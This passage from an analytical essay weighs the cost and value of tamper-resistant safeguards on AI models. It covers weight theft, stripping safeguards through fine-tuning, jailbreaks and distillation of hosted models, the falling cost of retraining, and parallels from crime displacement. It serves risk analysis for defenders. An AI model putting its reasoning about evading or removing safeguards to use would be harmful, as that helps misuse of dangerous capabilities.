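If each attempt costs \$10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, a successful theft costs \$40 million on average. RAND cites reported training costs of \$78 million for GPT-4 and nearly \$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so stealing such a model could be cheaper than training one, even allowing for failures.

Later users pay almost nothing for the weights, but only if the thief publishes them. The chance that an ordinary attacker can download the model is

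$$P(\text{public}) = P(\text{theft}) \times P(\text{publication after theft})$$

If a leading model's weights had a 20% chance of being stolen, and the thief had a 5% chance of publishing them, the chance of both happening would be 1%. Both inputs are invented, but the chance of publication is probably small if the thief is a state, which would lose its advantage by sharing. An insider with a political motive might be much more likely to publish. A criminal group might sell copies, and each buyer could leak one.

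Anyone who gets the weights still has to pay to run the model. In 2024, RAND estimated this cost at under \$5 per million tokens, and there seems to be no published estimate for a stolen 2026 model. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need two servers with eight H200s each. At the \$4 an hour per GPU assumed earlier, the servers would cost \$64 an hour, or about \$46,000 for a month of continuous use. An attacker with a short task could rent them for a day for about \$1,500.

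A very large leaked model would therefore spread less freely than LLaMA did. The NTIA, a US government agency, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where they are subject to takedown requests and other legal measures. A company could openly sell a stripped version of GLM-5.3 because anyone may use its weights, but a company selling a stolen model would be easy to sue.

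### Durable safeguards as insurance

A developer could also prepare for theft by making a closed model's safeguards hard to remove. RAND considers planning for harm after a theft important but leaves it out of its study, and no developer seems to have published a plan to use tamper-resistant training for this purpose. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing theft as one goal and preventing dangerous use through its products and inside the company as another, but neither goal covers the use of a stolen copy.

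The case for this insurance is that a thief who gave up on a stolen leading closed model could not simply download an open one that is as capable, especially for hacking. The safeguard also needs to last only until open models catch up, usually within months, though it would need to last longer if the model were stolen before release.

To put a value on it, let $s$ be the chance of a theft while the model is still ahead, $H$ the harm that would follow, and $b$ the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent. The insurance is worth

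$$s \times b \times H$$

In a made-up example with a 5% chance of theft, \$10 billion of harm if it happens, and a safeguard that prevents 2% of that harm, the safeguard's expected benefit is \$10 million. Pretraining data filtering took 0.83% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, which would be about \$650,000 for a training run that cost as much as GPT-4's. The actual cost could be higher, but even a safeguard that seldom works might be worth it.

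The main objection is that the most likely thief is also the one best able to remove the safeguard. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about \$20,000 on a trillion-parameter model if the cost rose in proportion to size. That attack failed, so a successful one would cost more. But even a hundred times as much would be \$2 million, which a state with a \$10 million operation could afford. The safeguard might stop a criminal who bought or found a copy, until somebody with more skill published a version with the safeguard removed.

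These defenses also make models less useful. TAR weakened one model's general knowledge so much that no company could have sold it. Filtering the training data does less harm to unrelated subjects, but it would also deprive the vetted biologists and security testers who pay for access to the filtered knowledge. The developer could train a separate unfiltered model for them, but a thief would then want to steal that model.

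Tamper-resistant refusals are a poor safeguard against misuse of stolen weights. If the developer adds them at the end of training, a thief can take an earlier internal copy that lacks them. Filtering the pretraining data protects every version that starts from that pretraining, including the base model. Filtering is probably worth using for narrow subjects that few customers need, such as how to make particular pathogens more dangerous. Hacking knowledge would be hard to remove without also making the model worse at programming, so for hacking a developer has to rely almost entirely on preventing theft.

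## What would it cost to train a model without safeguards from scratch?

Training a model without safeguards costs from about \$20,000 for a small scientific model to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading chatbot. This cost limits how expensive any safeguard can make tampering, because an attacker who compares prices won't pay more to break a model than to train an equivalent one. The limit falls severalfold each year, although researchers disagree widely about the rate. It matters less for now because the known attacks cost far less than training, and anyone who downloads a safeguarded model gets the most expensive part of the work for free.

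### The ceiling on tampering cost

Under the minimum-cost rule, strengthening a safeguard has no further benefit once tampering costs more than training an equally useful model. If an adequate open model already exists, the attacker can use it for less than the cost of training and has no reason to train one.

Pretraining one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly \$63,000 at the \$4 a GPU-hour assumed earlier. The longest attack cost \$136 and failed, so the true cost of recovery lies somewhere between the two figures.

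### What a training run costs

The table puts approximate prices on models of different sizes.

| Model | Basis for the estimate | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Maiwald and colleagues' assumed prices | \$19,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* text model, 6.9 billion | GPU-hours at \$4 | \$63,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a large open model from September 2025 | Estimated computation at the same cost per operation | \$8–10 million |
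| Evo 2, 40 billion, trained on genomes | Rough estimate | \$10 million |
| Leading closed model, 2026 | Published estimates | Hundreds of millions |

The DeepSeek figure is the roughest. Epoch AI puts the model's training at $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, according to a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety institute MIRI. At the cost per operation in *Deep Ignorance*, that training would cost \$7.6 million to \$10.5 million, depending on whether the *Deep Ignorance* operation count includes calculations its cluster repeated to save memory. A developer with its own chips or a better-tuned cluster would pay less.

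Estimates for the largest models vary because people count different things. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that in April 2024 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said a leading model cost about \$100 million to train and expected runs to cost \$5 billion to \$10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Costs seem to have risen more slowly than he expected. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 and projections of \$1 billion to \$3 billion for late 2027. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016.

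That growth is in the cost of training frontier models. For an attacker who needs a fixed level of capability, the cost falls each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with less computation.

### Failed runs, staff and data

These prices cover only the final training run, which *Sovereign by necessity?* calls "only the visible tip". A developer also pays for experiments, abandoned runs, researchers and data. A very large run also needs power and cooling equipment that can take years to install. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data-related costs, including the practice environments they use for reinforcement learning. No public breakdown of these costs seems to exist for a leading 2026 model.

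An attacker could avoid some of this spending by copying a published recipe. The remaining cost depends on the size of the model. If three full-length runs fail before one succeeds, the computing bill is four times that of a single run. That comes to \$76,000 for the protein model, which a small group could still afford, but \$40 million for a model like Evo 2.

With small models, staff can cost more than computing. Three students built Boltz-1 in four months, which adds up to one person-year of work. At an assumed \$150,000 a year, that is three times what it might cost to train AlphaFold 2 today. The cost of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend on a small model, and it doesn't show whether they could build one at all.

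### When an attacker needs only part of the model

The most an attacker would have to spend may be well below the cost of training an equivalent model. Much of what a developer pays for is of no use to the attacker, such as the ability to write poetry or summarise contracts. For example, someone who wants to score mutations can train a protein model for thousands of dollars.

This is harder with a chatbot, because a model trained only on virology papers would be bad at understanding questions. But an attacker can download a model that was trained on filtered data and already handles language and science, then pay only to train it on the material the filter removed.

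Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much data a model needs to learn a skill withheld from its earlier training. They trained models on chess games, chemical notation, web text and other material, withheld the training signal for a particular skill, and later restored it. Their largest filtering experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text with only 3% of the usual amount of the programming language Rust. At the same stage of general progress, the filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time and the ordinary one 76%. After a return to unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens the ordinary model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

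The filtered model's ability to write usable code took longer to recover. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% of the ordinary model's. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% and 41%.

Thirteen percent of a large training run would be a serious expense, but little of the added text was Rust. Rust made up about 0.22% of the unfiltered text, so the added Rust came to about 0.03% of the original training. An attacker who trained mainly on Rust might need much less computation, although Marosi and Antal didn't test this. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* failed even though its relevant text came to about 0.06% of the original training. Rust may be easier to relearn because it resembles other programming languages and because the filter left some of it in.

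The chess experiments suggest why a model can learn the missing part with so little training. Marosi and Antal trained models on games in which no king was ever in check, then showed them a first check from other games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of cases, almost as often as models trained on all games (68% to 71%). They had learned from the rest of chess what a good reply looks like. In a related test, a model with no training on replies to check gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. The main thing it lacked was the rule that it had to respond.

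Better-trained models also needed less data to recover withheld knowledge. When the team withheld the capitals of countries from two 7-billion-parameter models, learning them near the end of training took 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch. Two saved checkpoints earlier, it took 22% and 15%, and from the earliest checkpoints the models never reached the target. One of the final models needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the true list, so it had already picked up part of the answer from other text.

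Marosi and Antal found a fairly regular relationship behind this. They measured how far an ordinary model at the same stage of general progress exceeded the target skill level, in log-odds (one unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7). Each extra unit cut the data needed for recovery about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in chemical notation.

These skills are harmless and much simpler than those a weapons project requires, and the researchers already had the missing data. But the results suggest that improving a filtered model also makes its missing knowledge cheaper to restore.

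### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation, or training a model to imitate another, takes less computation than ordinary training because much of the learning was already done in training the original. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. The 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the original.

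Even with these savings, leading models may still be expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of matching the previous generation of leading models will fall from tens of millions of dollars to single-digit millions. In its scenario, the developer starts from an open base model and combines distillation with reinforcement learning, so this isn't really training from scratch either.

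Distillation also requires a teacher model that has the dangerous capability and will demonstrate it. An attacker with a stripped open model already has that capability, and would gain only a smaller model that costs less to run. Distilling a hosted model makes more sense, because the attacker would get a private copy that the company can't cut off. But the attacker would have to get past the safeguards on many requests, and the company would have a good chance of noticing that much traffic. If developers had filtered the same knowledge out of every capable model, there would be no teacher to copy.

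### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Researchers agree that the computation needed for a given capability falls quickly, but their estimates differ by a factor of 20.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 language models | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Leading models on many benchmarks | About 6 times | 1 to 50 |
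| MIRI researcher, December 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 for the next year |

The first row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3. The table's range uses the 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch AI's later estimate, which uses updated data, ranges from a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

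The second estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, starts by putting models on one capability scale, even if they took different tests. The team then asked how much capability an increase in computation buys within a family of models trained in the same way. If capability rises by $a$ for each unit of the logarithm of computation, and better methods add $b$ a year at fixed computation, the yearly saving is

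$$e^{\,b/a} = e^{\,0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result depends heavily on $a$, which the team had enough data to measure in only three model families, all from Meta. The Llama 2 models imply a 4-fold saving per year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a 20-fold saving.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) addresses a question closer to the attacker's: how quickly others can reach a capability with less computation once somebody has reached it. It tracks the least computation that any model had used to reach each of several capability levels. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Latecomers can move faster than leaders because they know the goal is possible and can train on the leaders' outputs.

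The numbers behind this estimate vary widely. The yearly reduction was about 2 times at one capability level and 30,000 times at the level just below it. A critic in the comments argued that newer models may be better at benchmarks than at real work, and that reasoning models save on training partly by using more computation each time they answer. The critic still agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catching up, and forecast a reduction of about 13 times over the following year. The author's overall expectation was 20 times.

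Epoch AI's own best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Epoch AI acknowledges in its newsletter that this is odd, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Better training data probably explains much of the gain, and some improvements may only help in very large runs.

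Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence for the second explanation. Efficiency is usually estimated to have risen 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but for small training runs they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute most of the larger gain to two changes whose benefits grow with computation: a new model design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and data. Their experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, so the estimates for large runs are long extrapolations. If they are right, the price of training a small model has fallen much more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

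*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies can keep improvements secret, and costs would then fall more slowly for everyone else. For an attacker without a laboratory's private methods, a threefold fall in cost each year seems a reasonable cautious estimate. The catch-up rates are more plausible where a good teacher model is available.

### How long could a perfect safeguard last?

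Suppose Evo 2 had a safeguard so strong that breaking it cost as much as training the model, about \$10 million. Its protection would still shrink as training got cheaper. Hardware becomes perhaps 1.4 times cheaper each year for the same performance. Combined with a threefold yearly saving in computation, the total is 4.2 times a year. If the price starts at $S_0$ and falls by a factor of $g$ each year, it reaches $B$ after

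$$\frac{\ln(S_0/B)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

| Yearly saving in computation | Combined with cheaper hardware | Years until \$10 million falls to \$100,000 | Years until it falls to \$10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 8.4 times | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 16 times | 22.4 times | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 84 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The last two rows are hard to believe as forecasts, because nobody knows whether such rates can last for years. The rates also come from chatbots, which have many teacher models to learn from, so they may not apply to Evo 2, a genome model. Hardware may also improve more slowly. *Memory Scarcity* assumes a gain of only 10% a year if memory chips stay in short supply, which would change the times in the 4.2 row to 3.9 and 5.8 years.

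The same arithmetic shows how strong a safeguard has to be at the start. To stay above \$10,000 for three years while costs fall by 4.2 times a year, it must cost

$$\$10{,}000 \times 4.2^3 \approx \$741{,}000$$

to break today, or roughly \$700,000. If only hardware gets cheaper, about \$27,000 is enough.

Better pretraining methods make a new model cheaper to train, but they don't reduce the work of fine-tuning an old model whose size is fixed. Hardware prices are therefore a better guide to how the cost of tampering with a published model will change, unless somebody finds a better attack or better training data. The 4.2-fold annual rate applies to the cost of training a new model, which is the most anyone needs to spend to get the same capability. At that rate, if a model costs less than \$741,000 to train today, no safeguard can keep the cost of getting its capability above \$10,000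 for three years. The *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about \$840 to reproduce by then.

Training a model without safeguards eventually becomes cheaper than removing them from an existing model. Suppose a model costs \$10 million to train today and its safeguards cost \$1 million to remove. If training gets 4.2 times cheaper each year and removal gets 1.4 times cheaper, both will cost about \$490,000 after 2.1 years. After that, the strength of the safeguards no longer affects the cost of getting a model without them, because training a new one is cheaper.

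Training also gets cheaper while a safeguard is being developed. If a strong safeguard took two years to develop, a model as capable as Evo 2 would by then cost about \$570,000 to train from scratch, and less than three years later it would cost under \$10,000. A safeguard can at best give other defences more time, mainly for models that are still expensive to reproduce.

### Do larger models cost more to break?

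The \$136 attack was on a fairly small model, and the models people worry about most may be a hundred times larger. A simple way to describe how the cost grows is the power law

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^k$$

where $C_0$ is the cost of breaking a model with $N_0$ parameters, $N$ is the size of the larger model, and $k$ here measures how steeply the cost rises. If a larger model needs the same number of tokens to recover, the cost grows in proportion to size and $k$ is 1. It is higher if larger models need more tokens and lower if they need fewer.

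Take a model of 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and set $C_0$ at \$136:

- With $k = 1$, breaking it costs \$1,360.
- With $k = 2$, it costs \$13,600.
- To reach the \$27,000 needed for three years of protection when only hardware improves, $k$ must be about 2.3, which means that the larger model needs 20 times as many tokens.
- To reach \$741,000, $k$ must be about 3.7.

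A much larger model would reach \$27,000 at a lower $k$. At 1.4 trillion parameters, $k = 1$ is enough. The starting cost matters just as much, and \$136 is only a lower limit. If recovery at 7 billion parameters cost \$10,000, the 70-billion-parameter model would reach \$27,000 with a $k$ of only 0.44.

The best measurements of $k$ come from the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral data. A twentyfold increase in size raised the cost of recovery 47 to 79 times, which puts $k$ between 1.3 and 1.5. This favors defenders, because the cost grew faster than model size. But most of the increase in cost came between 150 million and 650 million parameters. From 650 million to 3 billion, $k$ was between 0.8 and 1.1, so the advantage may already be shrinking.

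The results for text are mixed. Rathi and Radford measured a falling share of pretraining tokens, but they had also trained the larger models on more text. A smaller share of a larger total can still be more tokens, so their result doesn't settle the value of $k$. In Marosi and Antal's tests on models of 20 million to 300 million parameters, restoring half of a filtered subject usually took 1.9% to 7.5% of the relevant text needed when training from scratch, and the share showed no trend with model size. For individual skills, the share fell by roughly half with each tenfold increase in size, even when they compared models at the same distance from the target.

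None of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Those tests didn't try to undo the model's data filter. Any value of $k$ for the largest open models would therefore be a guess.

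## When does a stronger safeguard change what an attacker does?

A stronger safeguard changes an attacker's choice only if tampering was their best option, and even then they may switch to the next-best option for a little more money or effort. Casual users tend to give up sooner than determined groups, because they have less money and skill and less at stake. Research on crime and terrorism broadly supports this, although people can probably switch between AI models more easily than between crimes.

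### A worked example

Suppose an open model scores 70 on some scale of dangerous capability, and a new safeguard raises the cost of tampering with it from \$200 to \$20,000. The attacker has three other ways to get an equally capable model. All the prices are invented:

- download a rival open model that has no safeguards, for \$50
- jailbreak a hosted model, for \$500
- train a new model, for \$2 million

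The attacker pays \$50 before the safeguard and \$50 after it, since the rival model was the cheapest route all along.

If nobody had released the rival model, the stronger safeguard would have moved the attacker from tampering, at \$200, to the jailbreak, at \$500. A safeguard that cost just over \$500 to break would have had the same effect as one that cost \$20,000.

The new safeguard would help if the hosted model's owner also improved its defences. If jailbreaking became impossible, the attacker's cost would rise to the full \$20,000. But stopping jailbreaks without the new safeguard would not help, because tampering would still cost \$200.

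Now add a free older model that scores 50. The table shows the attacker's bill before and after the new safeguard.

| Routes available besides tampering | Attacker needs 50 or less | Attacker needs 51 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, rival model, jailbreak, training | \$0 → \$0 | \$50 → \$50 |
| Older model, jailbreak, training | \$0 → \$0 | \$200 → \$500 |
| Older model, training | \$0 → \$0 | \$200 → \$20,000 |

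The safeguard makes no difference to anyone who can manage with the older model, whatever happens to the other routes.

### Attackers who can settle for less

The minimum-cost rule treats a model as either good enough or useless. Many attackers would accept a weaker model if the better one became too expensive. If $V(k)$ is what a model of capability $k$ is worth to such an attacker, they choose the route $r$ with the largest value of

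$$V(k_r) - c_r$$

where $k_r$ and $c_r$ are again the route's capability and cost. Suppose that each point of capability is worth $w$ dollars, and that the rival model doesn't exist. The better model's extra 20 points are then worth $20w$. Before the safeguard, an attacker would pay \$200 for them if $w$ was above \$10. Afterwards, $w$ has to be above \$25 to justify the \$500 jailbreak.

The safeguard therefore makes no difference to attackers who value a point at less than \$10, because they were already using the older, weaker model. Those who value a point at more than \$25 pay an extra \$300. Only those in between switch to the weaker model. An attacker who values a point at \$15 is only \$100 worse off after switching, but losing 20 points could make their plan much less likely to work, and that matters more to everyone else than the attacker's \$100 loss.

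Assuming that every point has the same value is a simplification. A model that almost builds a working exploit may be worth nothing to a criminal, so a fixed threshold describes that case better.

### Casual users and determined groups

Suppose 990 casual users and ten organised groups want a model that scores 70. Each casual user would spend at most \$300, and each group would spend up to \$100,000. If the cost of the cheapest route rises from \$200 to \$500, all the casual users give up but none of the groups do.

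The safeguard has stopped 99% of the people, but it could have reduced the risk by much less. If each casual user had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster and each group had a 1 in 100 chance, the expected number of disasters would fall by only 9%. If each casual user's chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected number would fall by 91%. Biological weapons are probably more like the first case, because making one takes much more than a model. Fake sexual images are more like the second, because almost anyone with a laptop can make them.

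*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) matches attackers with the fewest resources to phishing, and better-resourced ones to data theft or to ransomware attacks on small companies. For each pair, it estimates the risk without AI and then how much AI adds.

Skill matters as well as money, because most casual users depend on somebody else publishing a stripped copy. If $n$ people can break the safeguard and each has a chance $s$ of publishing the result, the chance that a copy becomes public is

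$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With $s$ at 10%, the chance is 88% if 20 people can break the safeguard, and 27% if only three can. A safeguard could therefore keep a model away from casual users without stopping any determined group. In the example, every group would choose the \$500 jailbreak rather than spend \$20,000 on a copy that others could use. A public copy would more likely come from someone who strips models on principle, like Heretic's developer.

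### Does crime move when prevention closes one route?

In 2009, the criminologists Guerette and Bowers tested the common objection that crime prevention only moves crime elsewhere, an effect called displacement. They reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example through better locks or identity checks. They found 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement or its opposite, with 574 checks in total. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether each check was consistent with either effect.

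The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell outside the places or targets that the measure covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. These percentages are shares of the checks, not of the crime prevented. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to compare the amounts, and in those, displacement to other places was smaller on average than the reduction in crime.

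An earlier review by Eck also found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. Researchers examined 383 zones surrounding the areas in a British community development programme and found displacement in 2% and a diffusion of benefits in 23%. Later reviews that combined the measured effects, instead of counting studies, also found diffusion at least as likely as displacement.

Switching to another AI model is most like what criminologists call tactical displacement, where an offender changes method. Only 49 of the checks were for tactical displacement, and 11 of those found it. Almost half of all the checks were for crime moving to a different place, which has no close equivalent for someone choosing a model.

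According to the research, career criminals are more likely to look for new targets or learn new skills, while opportunists are more likely to give up. When the authorities closed streets and increased policing at a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, because they had done it only as an easy way to make money. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no evidence that the fraudsters turned to other crimes.

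### Metal detectors and hijackings

Terrorists are a better comparison for the determined groups. *The Year of the Skyjacker* (Koerner) recounts that hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in the five years to 1972. Compulsory passenger screening began in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined how international terrorists responded to screening and five other policies.

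The study used quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model let the number of each kind of attack depend on recent numbers of every kind, to test whether a policy that reduced one kind had increased another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies reduced the number of times attackers seized buildings and held hostages, but increased assassinations in the long run.

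Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, much like businesses, try to make the most of scarce resources. If one type of attack becomes harder, they turn to similar ones. The fall in diplomatic incidents shows that making one kind of attack harder can also reduce another kind used alongside it.

Some of the fall in hijackings after airports introduced metal detectors may have come from the greater risk of a long prison term. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that the authorities caught every American hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. *Testing a rational choice model*, which analysed the timing of hijackings, found fewer new attempts when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Public Safety Canada's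 summary of the research also concludes that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but it describes the move to other attacks only as a possibility. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

Displacement can make things worse. In an account by NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concludes that when terrorists attacked people instead of well-protected buildings, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people. A safeguard on an open model could also help by moving the attacker, as in the example, from a private stripped model to a jailbroken hosted one, where the company has some chance of noticing. But a stronger safeguard on the hosted model could send the attacker to a private model that nobody monitors.

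### How far the comparison goes

The closest case from computer crime may be booters, websites where customers with little skill can pay to have a target flooded with traffic. Police have shut down many of them. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that earlier police actions caused large but often short-lived falls in activity, and that other booters took over some of the business. On crime forums, some users said they had moved to another site, while others had stopped or changed their practices. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018, one was back at a new address and among the world's million most popular websites within three days. Someone had registered that address six months earlier and kept it in reserve.

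Users of AI models probably resemble booter customers more than burglars. A burglar who moves to a new area has to learn where the cameras and exits are, which is one reason offenders tend to stay close to places they know. A hijacker blocked by metal detectors needed a different plan. Someone who switches from one open model to another can keep the same software and type the same questions, so displacement between models is probably more common than the crime figures suggest.

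Diffusion of benefits may also be weaker. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute this diffusion partly to offenders not knowing how far the increased risk extends. Someone deciding whether to use a private model can test it with almost no risk of arrest. They might still give up after hearing that open models no longer cooperate, but a short search would show them that this is wrong.

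The difference between opportunists and committed offenders seems more likely to carry over to AI models. Several extra hours of work would put off someone who is only curious, but not a group that has already spent months on a plan. Nobody seems to have measured this, and private use leaves few records. The best direct example is the platform that, with almost no effort, sent scientists' requests to other models after Anthropic blocked them.

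### Two meanings of marginal deterrence

Marginal deterrence can mean the effect of one more unit of punishment or cost. The economist Rasmusen uses the term this way in a model of crime where more punishment always deters some people but never everyone. He assumes that the first small punishment has the greatest effect per unit.

For tampering, let $N(C)$ be the number of attackers willing to pay at least $C$, the cost of the cheapest adequate route. If tampering costs $c_t$, the number deterred by one more dollar of tampering cost is approximately

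$$-\frac{dN}{dC}\times\frac{dC}{dc_t}$$

The second factor is 1 while tampering is the cheapest adequate route and 0 once it isn't. In the example without the rival model, making tampering a dollar more expensive can deter people until it costs \$500. After that, further increases deter nobody, however many people have small budgets.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler uses the term "marginal deterrence" for what stops an offender from committing a more serious crime. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal \$5,000, so punishments have to rise with the seriousness of the crime. The same is true of other costs society can impose on offenders, such as the cost of making convincing counterfeit money, and a safeguard imposes a cost of this kind.

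By this reasoning, developers can weaken their own protection by refusing too much. A security tester who gets a stripped model because the original refused a legitimate exercise now has a model that will also discuss poisons, and can ask it for something much worse without any extra work. Developers can avoid some of this by refusing fewer harmless requests and keeping the strongest safeguards for the most dangerous subjects. Filtering information about pathogens out of the pretraining data also helps, because a model stripped for ordinary hacking would still lack that knowledge.

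### Are safeguards pointless when substitutes exist?

The argument that tamper resistance is pointless has considerable force, but it depends on several premises:

1. Another model already gives attackers the capability they need.
2. They know about it.
3. They can switch to it at little cost.
4. Having both models would be no more useful than having one.
5. The substitute will be available soon enough that any delay is unimportant.

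If all five are true, a stronger safeguard doesn't reduce misuse, and the developer could spend the money on something better. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines similar conditions for the related question of whether a company can safely weaken its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones.

Open models are close substitutes for one another on ordinary scientific questions, but GLM-5.3 had no open equal at building exploits when it came out. The argument that an attacker can switch to another model doesn't apply to the most capable model until a rival catches up. Defenders also most need a lasting safeguard on that model, but nobody has yet shown one that holds on a model the size of GLM-5.3.

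Williams and colleagues question whether bad actors know which model would help them most. They may use a famous model instead of a more dangerous, lesser-known one. The researcher who planned bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weakest models may be an example. But stripped models are easy to find, so lack of awareness mainly protects against people who don't look for them.

Switching to another model probably takes little money or effort in most cases, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, although moving from a hosted model to an open one can require hardware and technical skill. Someone who already runs one large open model can usually run another. A novice who has used only a chat website may find the move difficult, unless a company sells access to a stripped model through its own website.

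Williams and colleagues think a second model would probably add something, because models have different strengths and a person can combine them. This is convincing for a chatbot and a biological AI model, which do different jobs, but less so for two chatbots of similar strength, since the second may do little more than check the first one's answers.

*The value of delay.* Suppose a new model would cause expected harm worth $h$ each month if it had no safeguard, and an equally capable substitute arrives after $T$ months. A safeguard that completely blocks misuse for $L$ months prevents harm worth

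$$h\times\min(L,T)$$

If $h$ is \$1 million a month and the substitute arrives after five months, a safeguard that lasts two months prevents \$2 million of harm. One that lasts five months prevents \$5 million, and so does one that lasts five years. The delay is worth more if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that the new model can find. If a substitute is already available, $T$ is zero and the safeguard has no benefit.

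The premises are therefore most plausible for a knowledgeable person who wants facts that many models can provide, and least plausible for a novice or anyone who needs the newest capability. The argument also covers only deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that accidental harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people who use a model, so safeguards can protect ordinary users even when attackers have many substitutes.

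### Measuring the risk a release adds

Researchers usually discuss substitutes in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. The best-known framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. For a particular kind of misuse, they ask researchers to:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
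2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence of the risk that open models add
5. consider how easily society could defend against it
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not that this added anything to what a person could find on the internet. They note that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, even if it doesn't show that open models increase the risk.

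They also worked through two cases, one of which was finding software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. In 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models. Their judgement of the risk needs revisiting now that an open model can build complete exploits for parts of Chrome.

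Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let non-experts make them of a particular person on an ordinary laptop. The researchers add that people will continue to misuse the models already released, even if future ones have robust safeguards. A safeguard on the next image model may therefore remove very little of the risk.

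This example shows why the risk from a release and the benefit of a safeguard need separate calculations. Let $R_0$ be the total risk if the developer doesn't release the model, $R_u$ the risk if it releases the model without a safeguard, and $R_s$ the risk if it releases the model with one. Then

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_s - R_0, \qquad \text{benefit of the safeguard} = R_u - R_s$$

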